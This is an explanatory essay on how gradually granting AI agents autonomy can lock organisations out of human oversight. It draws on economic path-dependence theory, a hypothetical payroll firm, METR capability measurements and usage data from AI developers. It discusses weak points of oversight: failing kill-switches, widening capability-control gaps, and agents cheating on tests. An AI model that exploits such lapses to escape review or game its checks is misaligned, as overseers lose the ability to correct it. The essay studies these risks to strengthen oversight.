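# Path dependence in the deployment of autonomous AI agents, and the loss of human oversight over time

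## What path dependence means for AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that can use tools to act, such as by running code, calling other software services or sending messages, while a plain chatbot only produces text. Companies are giving agents more freedom to act without a person checking each step. In economics, a process is path dependent if earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, so that the order of events affects the outcome. For AI agents, the practical question is whether the way organisations use them today will make later, more capable agents harder to constrain.

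Suppose a firm that sells payroll software starts using a coding agent in January, and the agent asks permission before every command it runs. Nearly all the requests are harmless and they interrupt everyone's work, so in March the head of engineering switches them off. Output rises, and over the next year and a half the firm reorganises around the faster pace. It promises customers weekly releases instead of quarterly ones, moves four of its six code reviewers to other jobs, and rewrites its release system so that the agent's changes go live without a step for human approval. When a stronger model comes out, an engineer switches to it by changing one line in a settings file. The new model starts work that afternoon with the old model's passwords and database access, and it too can act without human approval.

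The firm's decision in March concerned a weaker system, and nobody ever decided that the stronger model should have this much autonomy. To bring approval back now, the firm would have to hire reviewers, rebuild its release system and disappoint customers, none of which would have been necessary if it had kept approval in March.

Organisations have long tied themselves to software platforms and infrastructure providers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds "software production lock-in", in which the way an organisation makes its software depends on particular AI models and production environments. The term describes part of the payroll firm's situation. The firm depends on a way of working that has no room for a reviewer, though not on any one model, since it swapped models in an afternoon.

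### Autonomy, capability and oversight

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving it, and capability is what the agent could do. Either can be high while the other is low. A weak model with every permission switched on has high autonomy and low capability, and the reverse is true of a very strong model inside a sealed test environment. At the payroll firm, autonomy jumped in March with no change in capability, and capability jumped later, at the upgrade, with no change in permissions. People connect the two through delegation, which means handing an agent a task together with the access it needs.

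Oversight is the ability of people to know what an agent is doing and to stop, correct or replace it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes it in similar terms, as monitoring agents in real time and overriding them where necessary. But a company that reports "human oversight" of its agents could have any of five different activities in mind:

- approving, where a person says yes before the agent acts;
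- watching, where a person follows the work as it happens;
- interrupting, where a person halts a task partway through;
- auditing afterwards, where a person reads the records, finds mistakes and corrects them;
- shutting down, where a person takes the agent out of service.

The payroll firm stopped requiring approval for the agent's actions in March. Its engineers had watched the agent while they waited for the next approval request, so a little later they stopped watching too, without noticing. Anyone at the firm can still interrupt a task if they know something is going wrong. The firm can audit the agent's work as long as it keeps logs and employs someone who can read them. One command still shuts the agent down, but after a year and a half of weekly releases, doing so would also stop the firm from shipping anything.

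*Regulating AI Agents* gives reasons to doubt the emergency measures in particular. Agents can work faster than people can follow, and some direct subagents. Kill-switches and rollbacks may fail when an agent has already done something irreversible. For example, restoring last night's database does not recover the salaries that the agent paid this morning. The paper also notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine what makes an agent worth deploying. These drawbacks are why people remove oversight, as the head of engineering did by turning off approval.

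### The claim in four premises

The worry about path dependence is really an argument, and it's easier to test in pieces:

1. Organisations grant agents autonomy step by step.
2. Each grant raises the cost of taking it back.
3. Later models inherit the access and the habits that earlier models left behind.
4. Safeguards do not grow as fast as what they must contain.

If all four premises hold, an organisation can arrive at an arrangement that it would never have chosen in a single step, and find it too hard to leave. If taking autonomy back stays easy, inherited access does little damage, because anyone who notices a problem can fix it. If safeguards keep pace, the difficulty of going back matters much less. Doubting that autonomy becomes hard to take back, or that safeguards fall behind, therefore weakens the argument more than doubting that autonomy arrives in small steps.

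Small increases in an agent's autonomy matter because people compare each one with the level just before it. For example, an engineer who lets an agent edit files without asking compares that with the previous week, when the agent could already read them. Records of the same users' permission settings over months would show whether autonomy grows this way. If most organisations set a level of autonomy once, after a deliberate review, and then left it alone, that would be evidence against this explanation.

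Rising cost is the hardest of the four to establish, because the evidence has to come from organisations that tried to go back, or at least priced the attempt. They could report how long it took to restore human checks and whether the people who used to do the checking still knew how. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they may not, because extended use of AI systems wears down the mental capacities that reliable oversight requires. This is a position paper, and a measured decline in a group of reviewers would be stronger support. If several firms had restored human approval in a week at little expense, that would be strong evidence against rising cost.

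Evidence of inheritance would come from what organisations do when they upgrade an agent's model. Some may review the agent's access whenever they change its model, or their vendor may reset permissions to a cautious default. Others will carry over the old settings, as the payroll firm did. Settings files and change records would show which happened, but outsiders seldom see them. Habits are harder to observe than access, and the best available sign is probably whether people check the new model's work more closely than they were checking the old one's just before the upgrade.

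Whether safeguards keep up with AI systems depends on how fast each improves. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express this relation as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have had margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Useful evidence would therefore include how often a given monitor catches a given kind of bad action, measured again with each generation of models.

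### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The payroll firm made its choices alone, but firms also watch one another. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how the choices of early adopters can determine what everyone after them adopts. He set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

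Two technologies, A and B, compete for many adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopter chooses the technology they value more at that moment and keeps it. Half the adopters are type R, who value A at 10 and B at 8, and half are type S, who value A at 8 and B at 10. If nothing else affected their choices, type R would always choose A and type S would always choose B, so the technologies would split the market.

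With increasing returns, each earlier adopter of an option makes it worth 0.5 more to the next person, because options improve as people gain experience using them. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, a type S adopter gets 8 + 0.5*a* from A and 10 + 0.5*b* from B. A is worth more to that adopter when 0.5(*a* − *b*) is greater than 2, which means A leads by more than four adopters.

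| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | S's payoff from A | S's payoff from B | S chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9.5 | 11.5 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 11 | 11.5 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | either |
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 11.5 | A |

Once A leads by five, both types choose A. Each new choice lengthens the lead, so type S adopters never have a reason to pick B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Arthur shows that one side is certain to get five ahead eventually, which here takes 25 adopters on average. Which side wins depends on who happens to arrive early, so even someone who knew everybody's preferences could not have predicted the result.

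Arthur also shows that a subsidy large enough to work early can be too small later. When A leads by five, type S prefers it by only 0.5, so a slightly larger subsidy for B would bring type S back to B. When A leads by 25, type S prefers it by 10.5, and the same subsidy would not change its choice.

For agents, option A is unreviewed operation and option B is reviewed operation. Type R firms prefer speed, and type S firms, perhaps hospitals and banks, prefer to have a person check. Each firm that drops review makes dropping it slightly more attractive to the next, because vendors design their products for unreviewed operation, engineers learn to work that way, and customers get used to the pace. Once unreviewed operation has a large enough lead, type S firms drop review too, even though they still like checking as much as before.

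The 0.5 bonus in this illustration is an invented number, and the results depend heavily on it. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Puffert, presents the same model with a bonus of 0.1 per adopter. The lead needed to tip the market then rises from four to 20, and the average wait from 25 adopters to 441. With no bonus, the market never tips. Anyone who says that agents show increasing returns should therefore say how large those returns are.

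The model also fits agents badly in two ways. Arthur's adopters choose only once, whereas a firm can change its permission settings at any time. AI agents also have owners who promote them, unlike the technologies in his model. Reviewed operation might have increasing returns of its own if the tools for checking an agent's work improve as more people use them.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to fit AI agents more closely. It replaces his fixed starting value with a ratio, P_A(n_A)/C_A, which is the quality of the results when n_A people delegate, divided by the cost of the process to them. It also keeps a term for the benefit of doing what others do. Delegating has a low cost, so the ratio is high at first. Past some critical level of adoption, quality begins to fall because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate what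 they receive. This fall should give firms a reason to resume checking, but they have also become less able to notice it.

### When taking autonomy back is worth it

Arthur's adopters are choosing for the first time. The payroll firm has a different decision to make, since it has already let go and must work out whether to return. A simple test covers it. Restoring a restriction is worthwhile only if

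(yearly harm avoided − yearly output lost) × planning period > reversal cost

where the reversal cost is the one-off expense of putting the restriction or the human role back.

Suppose that human review would prevent 3 million a year in harm, mostly wrong salaries and the work of fixing them, and would cost 1 million a year in slower output. The firm plans two years ahead, so restoring review is worth (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 million, before subtracting the cost of the reversal. Shortly after the decision in March, while the reviewers still work there, going back costs 0.5 million and the firm gains 3.5 million. A year and a half later, the reversal cost has grown to 6 million. Going back would now lose 2 million, so it makes sense for the firm to leave the agent alone, even though everyone there agrees that review prevents three times as much harm as it costs. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*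 states the same logic for technologies in general, with future gains discounted: people don't switch unless the gain exceeds the cost of switching.

These figures show how a firm's history can determine whether review is worthwhile. A firm that never gave up review should keep it as long as it prevents more than 1 million a year in harm. A firm that must pay 6 million to restore review, and plans over two years, should do so only if review prevents more than 4 million a year. Between 1 and 4 million, two firms with the same agent, customers and risks will rightly make opposite choices because one kept review and the other gave it up. If restoring review costs 0.5 million, the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.25 million, and history hardly matters.

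Path dependence is a matter of degree. In its strong form, lock-in, leaving the chosen path is no longer practical, and no harm the firm can plausibly expect would lead it to restore review. Much of what people call lock-in to AI is probably milder path dependence, which anyone willing to pay can reverse, though doing so is annoying and expensive.

The result of the test depends on the planning period. Over four years the same review is worth 8 million, enough to justify a reversal cost of 6 million, and the break-even point is three years. A firm that plans only a quarter at a time will therefore look locked in when one that plans further ahead would not.

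The result also depends on whose harm is counted. If 2.5 of the 3 million falls on the customers' employees and never comes back to the firm as a claim or a lost contract, the firm counts only 0.5 million. That is less than the output it would lose by restoring review, so it would decline to restore it even if the reversal cost were zero. The cause is that the costs fall on other people, not path dependence, so lowering the reversal cost would not help. The two problems look identical from outside, so not every unreviewed agent is evidence of path dependence.

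The stronger model changes both yearly figures. If it can do twice as much damage and review slows it by twice as much, the left side doubles to 8 million and restoring review is worthwhile again. If review would prevent 4 million in harm but now cost 3 million in output, the left side drops to 2 million and restoring it isn't worthwhile. More capable agents make oversight both more valuable and more expensive, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

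Finally, the harm figure is an estimate, often a poor one. Three million a year could come from frequent small errors or from one disaster of 30 million every ten years. A firm that has run its agent for eighteen months without a disaster will be tempted to estimate the harm at close to zero.

### The keyboard dispute

Economists have argued for decades about whether path dependence amounts to a failure, mostly using the example of typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computer keyboards still have the letter arrangement of an 1870s machine. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, had rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming, and the gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. The layout was not widely used at first. David estimated that there were not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States at the start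 of the 1880s. Rival designs without typebars did not have the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible keyboard.

Touch typing changed this. It appeared in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on the Remington layout from the start. David picks out three features of what followed. Machines and typists' skills had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. The system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. And typists could not easily unlearn what they had learned, so the investment was close to irreversible. Meanwhile, it was getting easier to build a typewriter with any keyboard layout. Manufacturers could change layouts more cheaply than typists could retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

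An AI agent's model, like the typewriter, is easier to replace than what has developed around it, such as the reviewers' skills, the release schedule and customers' expectations. Being able to switch models easily therefore offers little protection against this kind of lock-in, although buyers of AI often treat it as a safeguard.

In 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the facts in David's story. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert, who is sympathetic to David, reports another expert's estimate of about ten percent, but accepts that retraining would cost more than it was worth.

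Liebowitz and Margolis's second criticism was of the concept itself. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people fail to adopt a better arrangement that is feasible, even though someone knew or could have known about it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third degree a market failure, because only that kind of error is remediable.

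Liebowitz and Margolis also think such lasting mistakes are rare, because they require someone who knows enough to identify the better option but finds no way to gain from it. Arthur had constructed an example in which everyone begins by preferring A, which pays 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, over B, which pays 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer takes A, and nobody discovers that B would have been better for all of them once more than thirty had joined. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if the buyers know these payoffs, they can foresee the outcome and choose B together. If the owner of B knows them, the owner can sell below cost for a while and collect the profits later.

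By this standard, the payroll firm's position today is not inefficient, because reversal would cost 6 million and staying put is the best choice available. If anything went wrong, it was in March, and it counts as a failure only if the firm could have known better then.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, thought that this was the wrong question. He uses "path dependence" to describe a process that cannot escape the influence of its history, whether or not the outcome is good. A system is locked in when it has entered a region around a stable resting point and will not leave without an outside force or shock. It can be locked in to an excellent arrangement. David objects more sharply that judging lock-in only by whether escape is worth the cost takes that cost as given, when some of it might have been avoidable. On this view, the payroll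 firm's case matters because 0.5 million became 6 million, not because the firm would lose 2 million by going back today.

David's definition also allows lock-in to end, though people often use the word as if it were permanent. Puffert gives an example from farming. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but this fails if their neighbours spray, because the chemicals drift across and kill the predators. Whole districts therefore settle on one method or the other. New pests, or pests that resist the chemicals, have sometimes broken the pattern. For agents, a law, an expensive accident or a much better tool for reviewing their work might end lock-in.

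Britain's coal wagons are a better historical case than the keyboard, and they partly support both sides of the debate. British railways hauled coal in tiny, badly maintained wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites work by the historian Peter Scott which found that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent to society on the investment. The railways did not replace the old wagons because collieries and other private owners held them, regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation, and the savings would arrive only after most of the old stock had gone. After the state nationalised both industries following the Second World War, the problem went away fairly quickly. Liebowitz and Margolis were right that a bad arrangement survives only where something makes the remedy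 expensive, but here the expense came from property rules that could be changed. A good part of the cost of reversing the deployment of AI agents will also come from changeable rules, written into service contracts and delivery promises.

Liebowitz and Margolis's critique weakens the four-premise claim less than it may seem to, because the claim does not require anyone to have acted foolishly. If firms loosen control for good reasons and learn too late that they should not have, that is second-degree path dependence, and the agents are just as hard to constrain. The critics do have a point about the burden of proof. It is easy to show that a firm has come to depend on its agents, but this proves very little, since firms also depend on electricity. Proponents of the claim must show that a better alternative existed and that the order of events put it out of reach.

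### The Collingridge dilemma

The payroll firm could have known little in March. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, thought that anyone trying to control a new technology faces this sort of ignorance. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. The car was one of his examples. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have said what the changes should achieve.

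People usually cite Collingridge only for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wrote a good deal about how to live with it. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, which is the right-hand side of the reversal test. Where that cost is unknown in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if they are abandoned. He also wanted several technical options kept available at once. He listed the features that make a technology hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle.

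By that list, the only concern with a coding agent is dependence on specialised infrastructure. At first, a firm can install an agent in an afternoon and cancel the subscription at the end of the month. The dependence develops later, when the firm redesigns its release system around the agent. Collingridge described a similar process in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build power stations just in case, and consumers adjust to the plentiful supply until the forecast comes true. A firm that moves its reviewers to other jobs because it expects agents to need less review can make its forecast come true in the same way.

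Genus and Stirling also report that some later scholars find the dilemma's division between early and late too crude, because people keep shaping a technology in the middle of its development, when they know something about it and can still change some of it. This seems especially true of agents, because their makers can alter the default permissions of every copy with one update, which builders of nuclear reactors could not do. The dilemma does apply to the organisations that use agents, which change more slowly. But it doesn't specify when change stops being easy, so arguments about a deadline need separate evidence.

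*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, sorts past technologies by how well societies managed their dangers. Societies have done worse where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and where the technology consists of diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. Both descriptions fit AI agents. Societies have done better where people could build precautions firmly into equipment and bureaucratic routine, because path dependence then helps preserve those precautions. If the payroll firm had built its release system in January so that nothing reached customers without a reviewer's signature, the head of engineering could not have ended review in March by changing a setting, because removing the signature requirement would have cost money.

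## How fast agents are gaining autonomy

Autonomy and capability can rise separately, as they did at the payroll firm, but people often confuse the two when they discuss real agents. "AI can now do a week of work" could mean that agents succeed at tasks that take a person a week, that people leave them running for a week, or that they lead a week's worth of a company's research. All three have grown since 2025, but there is much better evidence on what agents can do than on how much freedom people give them.

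### What agents can do

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of capability. It introduced the measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

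1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. It runs the agent six times on every task, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
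4. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for stronger agents, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Take an invented agent with α = 4 and β = 0.8, and measure time in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same curve gives it a 92% chance on a four-minute task, 79% on a ten-minute task and 18% on a two-hour task. An agent with a half-hour horizon is therefore dependable only on much shorter jobs.

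A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in 20 minutes. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its human testers know nothing about the project beforehand, so agents should be compared with a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has worked on the same code for years.

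In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. Since 2019, the frontier horizon had doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time was about 131 days when measured since 2023, and about 89 days since 2024.

By then, METR's test suite had too few tasks that the best agents couldn't do to measure them precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, very different curves fit the data about equally well. The human completion times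 for the longest tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information for both figures, reports that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

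Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, rounded | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

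The pace may not have changed during 2026, even though the figures in this table seem to show a steady speeding up. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. Growth since 2023 does seem clearly faster than the seven-month rule that people quoted throughout 2025 implied.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual testers differ from one another. The doubling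 time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, and the public data cannot show whether they did.

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but doubt that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a human about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

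The weakness that matters most for oversight is judgement. An agent can be excellent at carrying out a plan and still be a poor judge of whether anyone should carry it out. METR's November tests included work that no program can score, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' results on that task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards models for correct results, which is straightforward if a computer can check the answer and hard if nobody will know for months whether a research direction was any good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics,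 where answers are easy to check.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) calculates that horizons inferred from benchmarks at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

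These OpenAI figures are consistent if success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so that an agent completes nearly half of three-hour tasks but fails a fifth of 12-minute ones. Naam's comparison has weaknesses, since it converts scores on a different benchmark index into METR's hours, and some requests in real offices are impossible as stated. But a firm that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work should care far more about the 80% figure than the 50% one, and probably even more about a 99% figure, which METR doesn't estimate because doing so would require many more tasks.

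### How long people leave agents running

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure how much freedom people allow agents at work, which capability tests can't show. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which thousands of other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions. From the API they drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as editing a file or sending a message, but they could not link the calls into sessions. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the data.

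The researchers timed turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

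They then got somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Either explanation would also weaken the case that growing trust caused the earlier rise, because a changing mix of users and projects can lengthen the tail as easily as shorten it.

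Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that hands parts of a job to subagents can do several hours of work in one hour. Both would shorten turns while unsupervised work stayed the same or increased.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of this size, that means about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement and about 8,000 that appeared irreversible.

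Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has thousands of them. But this pattern is a problem for oversight, because mistakes in complex work are the hardest to spot afterwards.

These figures have several limitations. The data cover only Anthropic's Claude models, one of which did the classifying. Anthropic's manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. They could still be too low, because a customer's staff may review the output later, outside Anthropic's view. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and counting by tool call gives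 extra weight to long coding jobs with thousands of small edits. About half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before relying on it, so the same autonomy would be less safe in a hospital.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It offered three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each model release if capability alone were driving the increase. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. Finally, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

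The comparison with METR is weaker than it looks because five hours is how long the task would take a person. An agent that worked seven times as fast would need about 43 minutes, and the gap between the two numbers would vanish. Anthropic cautions that they are not directly comparable. The five hours also refer to tasks at which the model fails half the time, and few people would say it can "handle" that level of autonomy.

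The smooth growth is better evidence, though it doesn't rule out capability as the cause. People may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement could produce a gradual rise in use. The staff figures are probably the best evidence for the overhang, because they show people stepping in less often while results improved. But they come from a company full of experts on the product, and people may have stepped in less simply because a better model needed less help.

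If there is an overhang, autonomy could keep rising for some time even if nobody released another model, as users caught up with what existing models can do. Slowing the development of new models would therefore not be enough to hold autonomy at its present level.

Later measurements suggest that people have been catching up quickly, although these measurements cover different products and count different things. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) looked at the company's coding agent, Codex. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests estimated at more than an hour and 25.6% for those estimated at more than eight hours. A user counts after one such request, so these shares measure what people have tried rather than what they do every day.

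By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside OpenAI were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That takes seven or eight agents working in parallel through an eight-hour day, or an average of two and a half running around the clock. Turn length doesn't measure this kind of growth, since eight agents with 45-minute turns do eight times as much unwatched work as one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured the same thing across the company's research organisation. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at API prices. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A rise in the hours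 agents work therefore doesn't mean an equal rise in the hours they work without human direction.

### How much research agents lead

An agent's autonomy matters more in AI research than in a task like tidying files, because AI research produces the next generation of agents and, ideally, the means of checking them. If agents lead more of that research, people will have less direct knowledge of how the systems they must later oversee were developed.

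Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, and it depends on how one divides research into pieces and what counts as leading a piece. Even if the estimated share is off by a factor of two, a rise this large in six months is hard to dismiss, provided the models applied the same standard throughout.

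OpenAI describes its own research more cautiously. Its agents did more of every kind of research activity in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a very small share of what they wrote, and people still decided which results to pursue. A short instruction can be consequential, so the volume of text is a poor measure of who is in charge. But OpenAI's description is consistent with METR's finding that agents are weaker at judgement than at execution, and it suggests that Anthropic's 26% reflects agents leading individual projects more than controlling the direction of research.

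AI can speed up research without leading it, since a tool can make a researcher ten times as fast without making any decisions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research, partly because the company's staff survey was too small and too vaguely worded to provide much evidence. METR followed with its own attempt in November.

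METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It measures improvement with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic gave the evaluators interviews and data on training runs, computing, unreleased models' scores and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3, and notes that the acceleration is much easier to see when unreleased models are included. On public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and then a return to the old pace.

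METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but this is the claim outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the public version contains no decisive evidence on the cause. The benchmark acceleration is reasonably well supported, but the claim that AI caused most of it rests largely on trust in METR.

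Doubling the pace of AI model progress would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much larger, though Cotra neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report. Models improve through more computing and better methods. If only the methods are advancing faster, they must advance about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour when computing stays fixed, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

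Each step in this calculation magnifies the uncertainty from the step before. With a speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same reasoning gives a labour speed-up of only 2 to 2.5, before allowing for easy discoveries. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) had estimated that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on how much code the researchers were merging, though others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. A doubling or more is therefore plausible on fairly modest assumptions, but a tenfold speed-up requires most of the assumptions to be right.

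### More work for the same reviewers

None of these trends measures oversight directly. During a 45-minute turn, someone may watch the agent throughout, someone may read the log that evening, or nobody may check it at all. Anthropic's 73% figure measures only whether a person is present, so a reviewer who approves everything unread counts the same as one who catches every mistake.

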